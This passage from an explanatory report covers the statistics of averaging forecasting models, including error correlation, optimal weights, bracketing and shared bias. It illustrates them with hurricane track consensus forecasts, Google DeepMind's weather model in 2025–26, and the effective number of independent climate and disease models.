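Averaging all 19 models removed 87 per cent of the members' mean squared error, but the best model was still far more accurate than the average. Without that model, the average narrowly beat the best of the remaining 18, but it was less accurate than the average of all 19. Adding an excellent model to a combination improves the average but also makes the best member harder to beat, so an average that fails to beat its best member is not necessarily poor.

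The best climate model's lead may also be partly luck, since with 19 models and only three temperatures to match, one model could easily come close by chance.

Disagreement among the models reduces the average's error only if it raises the spread by more than it raises the members' mean squared error. Suppose a fourth model in the first example predicts 2095. The spread rises from 21 to 691, but the members' mean squared error rises from 25 to 980. The average moves to 2050 and misses by 17 years instead of 2.

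Krogh and Vedelsby trained five otherwise identical neural networks, withholding 40 of 200 training examples from each, with as little overlap as possible between the withheld sets. They hoped this would make the networks disagree enough to more than make up for each having less data. The average was about as accurate as when every network had all 200 examples, and in other set-ups withholding data sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Winter and Nychka advise against choosing models simply to maximize their differences.

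### Two models

To tell whether an average will beat its best member, forecasters need to know how large the members' errors will be, as well as the spread. If they have some idea of the models' usual errors, they can work out what to expect. In the simplest case, there are two models and both are unbiased, meaning that each model's errors average zero over many forecasts. The better model has a typical error of s, and the worse model's typical error is k times as large, or ks.

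The other quantity that matters is the error correlation, r, which is the mean product of the two models' errors divided by the product of their typical errors. At r = 1, the models always err in the same direction and in the same proportion. At r = 0, one model's error doesn't indicate whether the other's is early or late. At r = −1, they always err in opposite directions.

If the two errors are a and b, the error of the average is (a + b)/2, and its square is (a² + b² + 2ab)/4. Over many forecasts, the mean of a² is s², the mean of b² is k²s², and the mean of ab is rks². Therefore

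mean squared error of the average = s²(1 + k² + 2rk)/4

The average beats the better model if this is less than s², which simplifies to

k² + 2rk < 3

The table shows the largest ratio this allows, and what it means if the better model has a typical error of 4 years.

| Error correlation, r | k must be below | Worse model's typical error must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 6.9 years |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 5.2 years |
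| 0.8 | 1.11 | 4.4 years |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 4.2 years |

In this example, model A misses each of four milestones by 4 years, and model B misses each by 5. The number in brackets is the error, and a plus sign means the forecast was too late.

| Milestone arrives | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2032 (+4) | 2033 (+5) | 2032.5 (+4.5) |
| 2031 | 2027 (−4) | 2036 (+5) | 2031.5 (+0.5) |
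| 2035 | 2039 (+4) | 2030 (−5) | 2034.5 (−0.5) |
| 2040 | 2036 (−4) | 2035 (−5) | 2035.5 (−4.5) |

The models err in the same direction twice and in opposite directions twice, so the error correlation is zero. The ratio k is 1.25, well below the limit of 1.73. The average has a typical error of 3.2 years, which is lower than that of either model. It still does worse than model A on the first and last milestones. If model B had predicted 2026 for the second milestone and 2040 for the third, it would have erred in the same direction as model A every time. The correlation would have been 1, and the average would have missed by 4.5 years on every milestone.

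The condition is hard to meet when correlations are high. If r is 0.9 and the typical errors are 4 and 4.5 years, the better model alone is more accurate than the average. The possible gain is also small. If two models each have a typical error of 4 years and r is 0.9, their average has a typical error of 3.9 years.

But a difference between 4 and 4.5 years is very hard to detect in a handful of past forecasts, and a forecaster who can't tell which of the two models is more accurate should average them.

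### The best possible weights

Equal weights can give a poor model too much influence. If the worse model instead gets a weight of v and the better one gets 1 − v, the mean squared error of the combination is

s²[1 − 2(1 − rk)v + (1 + k² − 2rk)v²]

At v = 0 this equals s², the error of the better model alone. When v is small, v² is much smaller still, so the middle term decides whether the error rises or falls. It falls if rk is less than 1. The worse model therefore deserves some positive weight whenever r is below 1/k, however inaccurate it is on its own. Plotted against v, the error is a parabola with its lowest point at

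v = (1 − rk)/(1 + k² − 2rk)

Wang and colleagues trace this way of setting weights to Bates and Granger, and to Newbold and Granger, who extended it to more than two forecasts in 1974. With these weights, the combination's expected squared error is never larger than the better model's. If the two models are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is below 1, the best weights are one half each.

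Suppose the better model predicts 2036 with a typical error of 4 years, and the worse model predicts 2043 with a typical error of 6 years. An equal-weight average gives 2039.5. The table shows the typical error of that average, and the date and typical error of the combination with the best possible weights.

| Error correlation, r | Best weight for the worse model | Date with the best weights | Typical error, best weights | Typical error, equal weights |
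|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 2038.2 | 3.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.5 | 14% | 2037.0 | 3.9 years | 4.4 years |
| 0.8 | 0% | 2036 | 4.0 years | 4.8 years |

At a correlation of 0.5, equal weights do worse than the better model alone, while the best weights reduce its typical error by about 26 days. That gain disappears if the worse model's weight reaches 29 per cent, twice its best value. Forecasters have to estimate the weights from past errors, and a fairly small mistake in the estimate can add more error than the best weights would remove.

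A correlation r of 0.8 is above 1/k, which is 0.67 in this example, so the formula gives the worse model a weight of −24 per cent. The combined forecast is early 2034, before either model's date. At this correlation, the two models make much the same error and the worse model makes more of it. If its date is later than the better model's, both dates are probably too late, so the formula moves the forecast earlier. This correction relies heavily on the estimated correlation. Krogh and Vedelsby, and Winter and Nychka, do not allow negative weights. Under that rule, the best choice here is to leave the worse model out.

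Winter and Nychka extended this result to any number of models. If every pair of members has a mean product of errors larger than the best member's mean squared error, no average with positive weights can beat the best member. For two models, this condition means that r is above 1/k. Lower correlations make it possible for an average to beat the best member but do not guarantee it, as the equal-weight result at a correlation of 0.5 shows.

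The formulas also help a forecaster decide which model to add to a combination. Suppose a forecaster has a model with a typical error of 4 years and can add one of two others. One is just as accurate, but its errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first model's. The other has a typical error of 6 years, with errors uncorrelated with the first model's. With equal weights, adding the equally accurate model gives a typical error of 3.9 years, and adding the less accurate one gives 3.6. The less accurate model is the better addition because its errors more often offset the first model's.

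### More than two models

Averaging more models reduces the error further, but only up to a point. Suppose n unbiased models all have a typical error of s, and every pair has an error correlation of r. The error of their average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring the sum gives n² products. Of these, n are a model's error multiplied by itself, with a mean of s². The other n(n − 1) are the product of two different models' errors, with a mean of rs². Adding these means and dividing by n² gives

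mean squared error of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero while r stays the same, so the mean squared error levels off at rs². The table shows the typical error of the average when each model has a typical error of 6 years.

| Number of models | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 years | 6.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
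| 10 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| No limit | 0 | 4.2 | 5.7 |

When the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of models does only as well as averaging two independent ones. Whatever the correlation, adding the second model gives half of the total possible reduction in squared error, and the first ten models together give 90 per cent of it.

Ignoring the correlation between models' errors makes a combined forecast look much more certain than it is. Suppose ten models predict an average arrival date of 2038. If their errors were independent, the average would typically be off by about two years, giving a range of roughly 2036 to 2040. At a correlation of 0.9, the typical error would be about six years, and the range would be roughly 2032 to 2044.

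Real models differ in accuracy, and *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations* (Käso, 2020) gives a more general formula that allows for this. It splits the average's squared error into a part from the members' error variances and a part from their covariances, which are the mean products of two members' errors when the members are unbiased. With ten members, the variances have a weight of 10 per cent and the covariances 90 per cent. The mean correlation between errors also cannot be strongly negative in a large combination, because its minimum for n models is −1/(n − 1), which is −1 for two models but only −0.1 for eleven.

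Käso used this to dispute Chan and Pauwels's explanation that simple averages succeed because they include many models. That explanation holds if the models' errors are uncorrelated, but they rarely are. Käso instead argues that competing models often have similar error variances, so averaging only has to reduce the variance modestly to beat the best one. Beyond about ten models, adding more makes little difference to whether the average beats the best model.

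This leads to a test for unbiased models that forecasters can apply if they have estimates of the errors and their correlations. Let q be the best member's error variance divided by the worst member's. If no correlation is negative, an equal-weight average does at least as well as the best member whenever the mean correlation is no higher than

(nq − 1)/(n − 1)

For five models with typical errors between 4 and 5 years, q is 16/25, or 0.64, and the limit on the correlation is 0.55. If the worst model's typical error is 8 years instead, the limit falls to 0.06. The test is stricter than necessary because it treats every member as equal to the worst one in accuracy, so a combination that fails it may still beat its best member. For two models with k = 1.3, the test requires a correlation below 0.18, although the exact condition allows up to 0.5.

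### Bracketing and shared bias

The formulas with correlations assume unbiased models, and forecasts of AI may well be biased. A model that predicts dates three years too late on average has a bias of +3 years. Its mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance of its errors around that bias.

An average of several models has the average of their biases. If one model is usually 5 years early and another 3 years late, their average is usually 1 year early. If one is 5 years late and the other 3 years late, their average is 4 years late.

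Suppose several models are each 3 years late on average, and each also has a random error of typically 4 years, uncorrelated with the others. One model then has a typical error of 5 years, since 3² + 4² = 5². Averaging two models reduces this to 4.1 years, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 3.0. Almost all the remaining error is the shared bias, which adding more similar models can't remove. If half of the hundred models were 3 years early on average instead, the biases would cancel and the typical error would be only 0.4 years.

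For a single event, an average can have a smaller error than its best member only if the forecasts fall on both sides of the outcome. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call this bracketing. Suppose one model predicts 2044 and another 2050, so their average is 2047. The table shows each error for three possible outcomes.

| Milestone arrives | Miss of the 2044 forecast | Miss of the 2050 forecast | Miss of the average |
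|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 4 years | 10 years | 7 years |
| 2045 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2046 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

If the milestone arrives in 2040, both forecasts are too late, and their average has the same absolute error as picking one at random would give on average. Its squared error is slightly lower, at 49 compared with a mean of 58 for the two forecasts, because the forecasts differ. But the average cannot beat the better forecast. Any average with positive weights lies between the earliest and latest forecasts, so if all the forecasts are too late, the earliest is at least as close to the outcome as the average is.

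If the milestone arrives in 2045 or 2046, the forecasts bracket it, and the absolute error of their average is smaller than the mean of their absolute errors. The average beats both forecasts only if the milestone arrives in 2046. *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) shows that when two estimates bracket the truth, their average beats the closer one as long as the other's error is less than three times as large. The two-model condition gives the same limit for a correlation of −1.

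Herzog and Hertwig measured how often bracketing happens. They asked 101 students to date 40 events from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century, and then to do it again. Some students just made a second estimate. Others had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and give a new date based on those reasons. The researchers also averaged each student's first estimates with those of another student chosen at random.

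| Second estimate | Pairs that bracketed the true date | Reduction in error compared with the first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, simply asked again | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| Same person, told to assume the first was wrong | 13.6% | 4.1% |
| Another person | 17.6% | 7.1% |

Bracketing was more common, and averaging more useful, when the second estimate drew on different knowledge. But in more than four out of five cases, even two different people's estimates failed to bracket the true date. The error reductions compare the average with the first estimate, not with the better of the two, which is harder to beat. The rates probably depend on the students and the questions, so we cannot infer from them how often AI forecasts bracket the outcome. Wang and colleagues think bracketing is rare among forecasting models in general, because they usually rely on overlapping information and similar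 methods.

The timeline forecasts from around 2022 show how a shared bias could affect an average of AI forecasts. The earliest of the five medians was 2039, from Metaculus. If transformative AI arrives before then, all five were too late, and no average of them with positive weights could have beaten the Metaculus forecast.

If transformative AI arrives in 2030, the four medians before 2100 will have a typical error of 20 years, and their average, 2048, will be 18 years too late. Their spread would have given little warning of this, because it shows only that the typical error is at least 8 years, even if we ignore the differences in their definitions.

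## The record of combined hurricane track forecasts

Hurricane forecasters have a long record of combined forecasts and outcomes, which AI forecasters lack. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the path of every Atlantic and eastern Pacific storm every six hours, up to five days ahead. After each season it measures how far the storms' actual positions were from those predicted by its own forecasts and by the models its forecasters consulted. It compares models only on cases that all of them forecast. Most errors below are in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.852 km).

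For most of the past 25 years, averages of several models, which hurricane forecasters call a consensus, predicted storm tracks better than any single model. A European model took a clear lead in 2007–08 but did not keep it. In 2025 an AI weather model from Google DeepMind overtook the consensus at most forecast ranges.

### How forecasters make a track consensus

Many weather models finish too late for the forecast they are meant to inform. The National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues its forecast from noon conditions at 3 p.m. Universal Time, but the noon run of the main American global model, the GFS, is not ready until about 4 p.m. Forecasters therefore use the 6 a.m. run. They shift its whole predicted track so that the predicted noon position matches the observed one, as the center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* explains. If the run put the storm 20 miles too far west at noon, every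 later position moves 20 miles east. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) report in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* that forecasters can use runs up to 12 hours old in this way.

The NHC's simple track consensus, TVCN, is the equally weighted average of the available members' shifted tracks. At least two members must be available. The Atlantic version is called TVCA and the eastern Pacific version is called TVCE.

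Storm positions have two dimensions, so errors can cancel in one direction and not in the other. Suppose one model puts a storm 60 miles too far north and 30 too far east, and another puts it 40 miles too far south and 30 too far east. The first misses by 67 miles and the second by 50. Their average is 10 miles too far north and 30 too far east, so it misses by 32. The models bracketed the storm from north to south, but both had the same eastward error, so averaging did not reduce it.

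A more elaborate consensus, the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), weights its members by their past performance and is designed to correct their biases. If a model's three-day forecasts have usually placed storms 30 miles too far east, the correction moves its next three-day forecast 30 miles west before combining it with the others. HCCA can therefore reduce a bias that all its members share, if the bias continues.

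### The early gains

James Goerss of the US Naval Research Laboratory published the first strong results in 2000. Buckingham, Marchok and colleagues report in *Short- and Medium-Range Prediction of Tropical and Transitioning Cyclone Tracks* that his consensus forecast was 16 to 23 per cent more accurate than its best member at ranges of up to 72 hours in the 1995 and 1996 Atlantic seasons. They also report that a later average of four models was 18 per cent more accurate than its best member at 96 hours in 2004–06.

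The hurricane track models were well suited to being combined. In *Applying clustering and ensemble prediction concepts to consensus Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting*, Elsberry and Carr (2000) pointed out that each model was sophisticated and had small systematic errors, and that the models differed in both their physics and their initial conditions. They also called the consensus free, because weather agencies were already running the models for other purposes.

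In *A History of Western North Pacific Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Skill*, Goerss, Sampson and Gross (2004) tested what happens as the number of models grows. They formed a consensus whenever at least two models from a given pool had produced a forecast. These are their results for 72-hour forecasts in 2002.

| Models in the pool | Mean error | Share of forecasts with a consensus available |
|---|---|---|
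| 2 | 357 km | 84% |
| 5 | 342 km | 89% |
| 7 | 329 km | 92% |
| 8 | 309 km | 97% |

The eight-model pool had a 13 per cent smaller error than the two-model pool. The comparison is not exact because the larger pools also covered forecasts for which the smaller ones had no consensus. Later additions normally help less, but the eighth model seems to have reduced the error by 20 km, while the third, fourth and fifth together reduced it by only 15 km. The difference in coverage may help explain this.

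The eight-model pool also had the advantage of producing a consensus almost every time, while a forecaster who relied on one model would have had nothing to use when its run failed or arrived late.

Between 1992 and 2002, improving the individual models reduced the consensus error more than adding new models did. The 72-hour errors of the individual models fell from around 600 km to just over 400 km, and the error of the two-model consensus fell from about 550 km to about 360 km. Adding six more models reduced the consensus error by roughly another 50 km.

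Forecasters also tried to improve the consensus by leaving out models they distrusted on a particular day. Buckingham and colleagues cite a 2007 study of the western North Pacific in which forecasters could not consistently beat the full consensus this way, even though they had years of experience with the models and saw the results of their choices within days.

### The European lead of 2007–08

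Fiorino (2009), in *Record-setting performance of the ECMWF IFS in medium-range tropical cyclone track prediction*, reviewed 72-hour forecasts and concluded that, as of 2008, no individual model had ever been more than 10 per cent better than the consensus in any year or ocean basin. Over periods of five to ten years, individual models were typically 15 to 20 per cent worse than the consensus. In his own data, the British model was 16 per cent better in the Atlantic in 2007, but he dismissed this exception because there were very few storms to compare.

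According to Fiorino, a good consensus requires that the members' errors not be too closely correlated and that every member be nearly as skilful as the best one. A model can therefore beat the consensus only by being much more accurate than its peers.

Before February 2006, the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was 15 to 20 per cent less accurate than the consensus. A finer grid, with points about 25 km apart instead of 40, helped mainly at longer ranges and brought the model level with the consensus at five days. In November 2007, ECMWF changed how the model represents convection, the rising of warm, moist air. Over the next 14 months, its 72-hour forecasts were about 20 per cent better than the consensus worldwide, in a sample of 432 forecasts.

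The lead was smaller in the Atlantic, where the European model had a mean error of 116 nautical miles in 2008 and the consensus had 129. Fiorino suggested that forecasts there might be approaching a limit. A study from the 1990s had estimated that chaos in the atmosphere would keep the average 72-hour error from falling below about 120 nautical miles. That estimate was too high, as even the simple consensus had an error of 98.8 nautical miles in 2025.

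Fiorino thought the result challenged the whole approach, and suggested that combining models might not be the way to improve forecasts. The next decade did not support this view, and *Ensemble Tropical Cyclone Forecast Performance And Prediction of Ensemble Forecast Error* (Goerss and Sampson, 2019) reports that consensus forecasts were still the main guidance for storm track, intensity and size at both American forecast centres.

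More recent scores also favour the consensus. Cangialosi and colleagues found that ECMWF's was the best individual model in the Atlantic over 2023–25, but had about 5 per cent less skill than the leading consensus forecasts at most ranges. The comparison left out Google DeepMind's model, which had only been available since 2025. Skill here means the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a simple baseline, which uses only the storm's recent motion and the typical behaviour of past storms:

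skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

A gap of 5 percentage points in skill means a larger percentage difference in error. If the consensus has 70 per cent skill, its error is 30 per cent of the baseline's. A model with 65 per cent skill has an error 35 per cent of the baseline's, about a sixth larger than the consensus error.

ECMWF may have lost its lead without getting worse, because a consensus can add a strong new model and its other members can catch up. The four-model average of 2004–06 did not include ECMWF, but TVCN and HCCA now do.

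### Google DeepMind's 2025 season

Google DeepMind's model learned from decades of weather data and records of past storms, whereas traditional models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere. The NHC first used the DeepMind model in real time in 2025. The table compares the mean track errors, in nautical miles, of the leading Atlantic forecasts that year. GDMI is the DeepMind forecast. The NHC's own forecasters make the official forecast after considering all the models.

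| Forecast | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDMI | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| HCCA | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| TVCA | 36.2 | 60.1 | 98.8 | 139.6 | 189.7 |
| Mean of the American GFS ensemble | 40.1 | 68.4 | 100.4 | 146.4 | 192.3 |
| ECMWF | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
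| GFS, single run | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

At 72 hours, GDMI's error was 24 per cent smaller than HCCA's and 33 per cent smaller than TVCA's. This was a bigger lead over a simple average than ECMWF's in 2008. The consensus forecasts still performed as usual against the physics-based forecasts. TVCA narrowly beat the best physics-based forecast, and its error was 15 per cent smaller than the mean error of the eight in the comparison.

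Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's 72-hour forecasts were as accurate as other models' 48-hour forecasts. GDMI had about the same advantage over ECMWF in the 2025 Atlantic results, where its 72-hour error was close to ECMWF's 48-hour error. But it was only half a day ahead of HCCA, the best combination, whose 60-hour error equaled GDMI's 72-hour error.

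At five days, HCCA was 6 per cent more accurate than GDMI. TVCA was less accurate than four individual models, including ECMWF and GDMI. The physics-based models' errors varied widely at this range, from 174.5 for ECMWF to 362.3 for the GFS, and equal weights do poorly when members differ this much.

The official five-day forecasts also put the storm an average of 120 nautical miles too far to the east-northeast, compared with a bias of 11 nautical miles in the previous five years. NHC forecasters rely on the models, so many of the models probably erred in the same direction, and TVCA would have kept that shared error. HCCA tries to correct its members' biases, which may have helped it here.

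The five-day results are weak evidence for any ranking. The NHC issues forecasts every six hours, so a storm that lasts ten days yields about 20 five-day forecasts, which tend to share the same errors. The 59 forecasts may therefore come from only a handful of storms. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms of the season because GDMI was not yet available.

At the end of the season, former NHC branch chief James Franklin calculated that the DeepMind model had beaten all the other models on both track and intensity. He still urged caution because it was new and in some ways harder to use than the older tools (Freedman 2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*).

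The eastern Pacific is a useful check because it had different storms. GDMI was slightly less accurate there than HCCA and the simple consensus at 12 hours, but much more accurate at longer ranges. Its five-day error was 87.3 nautical miles, compared with 121.3 for HCCA and 128.3 for the simple consensus. In the Atlantic, its advantage was at short and middle ranges. GDMI's lead at 72 hours is therefore well supported across the two basins, but one season is too little data to tell at which other ranges it has a lasting advantage.

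The table shows that a different method was most accurate for 72-hour forecasts of storm strength in the eastern Pacific than for track forecasts. Strength errors are in knots of wind speed.

| Eastern Pacific, 72 hours, 2025 | Track error (nautical miles) | Intensity error (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| GDMI | 45.3 | 12.9 |
| Best other individual model | 71.0 | 12.0 |
| Simple consensus | 64.7 | 12.0 |
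| HCCA | 57.3 | 11.3 |

In forecasting track, the second-best individual model had an error 57 per cent larger than GDMI's, and both combinations did worse than GDMI. In forecasting intensity, the best individual models performed similarly. The simple consensus matched the best of them, and HCCA beat them all. The track and intensity results come from the same 87 forecasts, so differences between storms or seasons cannot explain the contrast. The contrast fits Fiorino's second condition, that the members must be similar in skill.

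Picking a single model instead would have been hard. In the same year, the GFS was the best of the physics-based forecasts at 24 hours in the eastern Pacific and the worst of them at five days in the Atlantic.

### An average of 50 runs

GDMI is also an average. It is the mean of the 50 predictions that Google DeepMind's system produced for a storm each time it ran in 2025. The 2025 results therefore compare an average of many runs of one model with averages of several different models.

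The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small difference in the starting conditions can grow into a large difference in a hurricane's track a few days later. Averaging many runs of a model smooths out much of this random variation, but it cannot remove the model's own errors, since every run shares them.

The NHC scores both a single run of the American GFS and the mean of a GFS ensemble, which gives some idea of how much this kind of averaging helps. In the Atlantic in 2025, the ensemble mean's error was 22 per cent smaller than the single run's at 72 hours and 47 per cent smaller at five days. In the eastern Pacific, it was only 1 per cent smaller at 72 hours and was 4 per cent larger at five days. The ensemble runs use a coarser grid, which may offset part of the gain from averaging. Buckingham and colleagues found a similar difference between basins for 2006–08, when the ensemble mean improved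 on the single run beyond four days in the Atlantic but was less useful in the western Pacific.

GDMI's success shows that an average of different models can do worse than the average of one model's own forecasts if that model is accurate enough. It isn't evidence against averaging in general, because GDMI is itself an average.

### Mixing the leader with the rest

A forecaster who knew in advance that GDMI would be the best model might still gain by mixing it with a consensus. The condition for two unbiased models, k² + 2rk < 3, is a rough test of this, where k is the ratio of the models' typical errors and r is the correlation between their errors. The test is rough because it uses squared errors, while the NHC reports mean distances, and because some of the forecasts were biased.

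| Mixed with GDMI, Atlantic 2025 | Error ratio | Even mix beats GDMI if the correlation is below | Consensus deserves some weight if the correlation is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVCA, 72 hours | 1.49 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| HCCA, 72 hours | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| TVCA, 120 hours | 1.10 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

At 72 hours, an even mix of GDMI and TVCA would beat GDMI only if the correlation between their errors were unusually low. HCCA is a better choice to combine with GDMI because it is more accurate than TVCA. At five days, GDMI and TVCA were so close in accuracy that an even mix would help even if their errors were strongly correlated.

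If the correlation between the errors of TVCA and GDMI is between 0.27 and 0.67, the best mix at 72 hours still gives TVCA some weight, but less than half. At a correlation of 0.5, an even mix would have a typical error of about 72 nautical miles, which is worse than GDMI's 66.5. The best weight for TVCA would be 15 per cent, which would reduce the error only to about 65.

Combining AI and physics-based models could bring some benefit. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett, the NHC's science and operations officer, explained that the two kinds of model make different types of errors because they use different methods. But different methods do not make the errors independent. The DeepMind model's training data include physics-based models' reconstructions of past weather, so it could have inherited some of their mistakes.

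The same arithmetic shows that adding a much better model to a simple consensus can improve the consensus but still leave it less accurate than that model alone. Suppose GDMI becomes one of six equally weighted members, and the other five together are as accurate as TVCA was in 2025. If the errors of GDMI and the other five have a correlation of 0.5, the 72-hour error of the new consensus is about 88 nautical miles. That is 10 per cent lower than the error of TVCA without GDMI, but a third higher than GDMI's. Even with a correlation of -1, the error would be about 71 nautical miles, still higher than GDMI's, because five-sixths of the weight goes to the less accurate models.

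### The 2026 season

The NHC added GDMI to its simple consensus. In April 2026, the Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere reported that GDMI's results had prompted work to rebuild both the simple consensus forecasts and HCCA with GDMI as a member (CIRA, 2026). In *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, Norcross (2026) explained that the reason for the plan was that no model is perfect and combinations usually do best.

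By June, according to the National Hurricane Center, TVCN had six possible members: GDMI, the GFS ensemble mean, the ECMWF and British global models, and two American models designed for hurricanes. The centre's list of HCCA's members did not include GDMI.

GDMI kept its lead on storm tracks. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives Franklin's figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. GDMI was ahead of every other publicly available track forecast, and up to 30 per cent ahead of the official forecast at five days. This suggests that GDMI alone was also more accurate than the new TVCN, as expected from the calculation for six equal members.

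The sample leans towards the Pacific, where GDMI's long-range forecasts had already been strongest in 2025. The Atlantic had no hurricane until October, the latest start on record. Still, a forecaster who had chosen GDMI for 2026 based only on its 2025 results would have chosen well. GDMI had the largest lead of any model in 2025, and a large lead is less likely than a small one to be luck.

The combination, HCCA, also had the smallest intensity errors up to early September, while GDMI, the DeepMind model, was about level with the official forecast. In 2025, GDMI beat HCCA on intensity at most lead times in the Atlantic but not in the eastern Pacific, so neither is consistently better.

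Forecasters value consistency as well as accuracy. Emergency managers may order evacuations based on a forecast, and one that swings back and forth every six hours is hard to act on. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, GDMI had the smallest average track error, but its predictions jumped around far more than the official ones. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. In 2023–25, the official Atlantic forecasts also changed less from one cycle to the next than either HCCA or TVCA. The NHC accepts some loss of accuracy in return for this stability.

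The NHC departed furthest from an even blend in October, when it forecast Hurricane Isaias. Many physics-based models shifted between tracks and generally predicted a weaker storm. The forecasters followed DeepMind's predictions closely because the AI models had been more consistent from run to run for this storm, according to NHC director Michael Brennan in KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. The conventional models had at first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, but Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, in the area DeepMind had predicted from the start.

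Brennan said in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), published after Isaias, that the centre still blends the best models because every storm is difficult in its own way. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, named both DeepMind and HCCA among the best performers in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), and warned that individual models can change their predictions wildly between runs.

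## How to tell whether forecasting models are independent

Hurricane forecasters can use their models' past errors to measure how independent the models are, but AI forecasters mostly have to infer it from what their models have in common.

### The effective number of models

Five models that always make the same error are worth no more than one. The effective number of models is how many fully independent models would reduce the error as much as the actual members do. Goerss and Sampson calculate it as

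effective number = (mean error of the members ÷ error of their average)²

A storm forecast can be wrong along the storm's path or to the side of it. If n models have independent, unbiased errors in both directions, averaging their forecasts divides the error in each direction by √n, and so divides the typical distance from the storm by √n. Dividing the models' typical miss by the average forecast's typical miss and squaring the result therefore gives n. Correlated errors cancel less, which makes the result smaller. If five models miss by 100 miles on average and their average forecast misses by 80, the effective number of independent models is (100/80)², or about 1.56.

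The table gives Goerss and Sampson's results for the 2017 Atlantic season. TVCN, the simple consensus, then combined five different models. The other three forecasts each averaged many runs of a single model.

| Forecast | Members | 24 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVCN | 5 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.57 |
| European (ECMWF) ensemble | 50 | 2.20 | 2.23 | 2.56 |
| British ensemble | 35 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
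| American (GFS) ensemble | 20 | 1.88 | 1.54 | 1.42 |

TVCN's five models were equivalent to about one and a half independent models. The 50 European runs were equivalent to more than two, although they all came from the same model.

For unbiased members of equal accuracy, the effective number depends only on n and the error correlation r:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Solving for r gives

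r = (n ÷ effective number − 1) / (n − 1)

If five models are worth 1.5 independent models, the correlation between them, r, is (5/1.5 − 1)/4, or about 0.6. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent models.

An effective number of 1.5 makes the average's error 18 per cent smaller than the members' mean error, since 1/√1.5 is 0.82. The average then beats its best member unless that member's error is more than 18 per cent below the mean. The average of strongly correlated models can therefore still beat the best of them if none is much more accurate than the rest. For example, RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, notes that the mean of all the climate models generally matches observations better than any individual model, even though the models share many errors.

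A high effective number does not guarantee an accurate average. The average's error is the members' mean error divided by the square root of the effective number, so the members' accuracy matters as much as their independence. In 2017 the European ensemble had a higher effective number than TVCN, but its average was only about as accurate. At 72 hours, this implies that a typical European run's error was about 23 per cent larger than a typical TVCN member's. Adding random mistakes to every model would even raise the effective number, because the members' mean error would rise faster than the average's error.

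Disease forecasters have found a similar lack of independence. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined 28 models of weekly case numbers and estimated that averaging them would have reduced the error by 97 per cent if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated. The actual reduction was 34 per cent. If these figures refer to squared errors, as the 97 per cent suggests, averaging the 28 models reduced the error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would have.

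### Shared ancestry in climate models

Climate models are often descended from the same earlier models. *Climate model genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found that most models in a new generation were strongly tied to their predecessors, and that some also shared ideas and code with other models. *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (Kuma and colleagues, 2023) sorted climate models into 12 main families.

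Large families of related models can shift the combined result. In *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread*, Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2022) studied 37 models' estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weighting each family equally, instead of each run, lowered the median by 0.43°C. The models with high sensitivity had many relatives, so counting every run had made high sensitivity seem better supported than it was.

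Shared code explains only part of the similarity between models. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 models with observations of 35 climate quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover. They mapped each model's errors and calculated the correlations between the maps. Nine pairs of models were especially similar, and the models in each pair came from the same research centre or shared code. But the remaining models also resembled one another. All 24 together were equivalent to only three or four independent models, and adding a 25th would have provided much less new information than adding an independent model.

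Those figures come from a different formula, which uses the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations:

effective number = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

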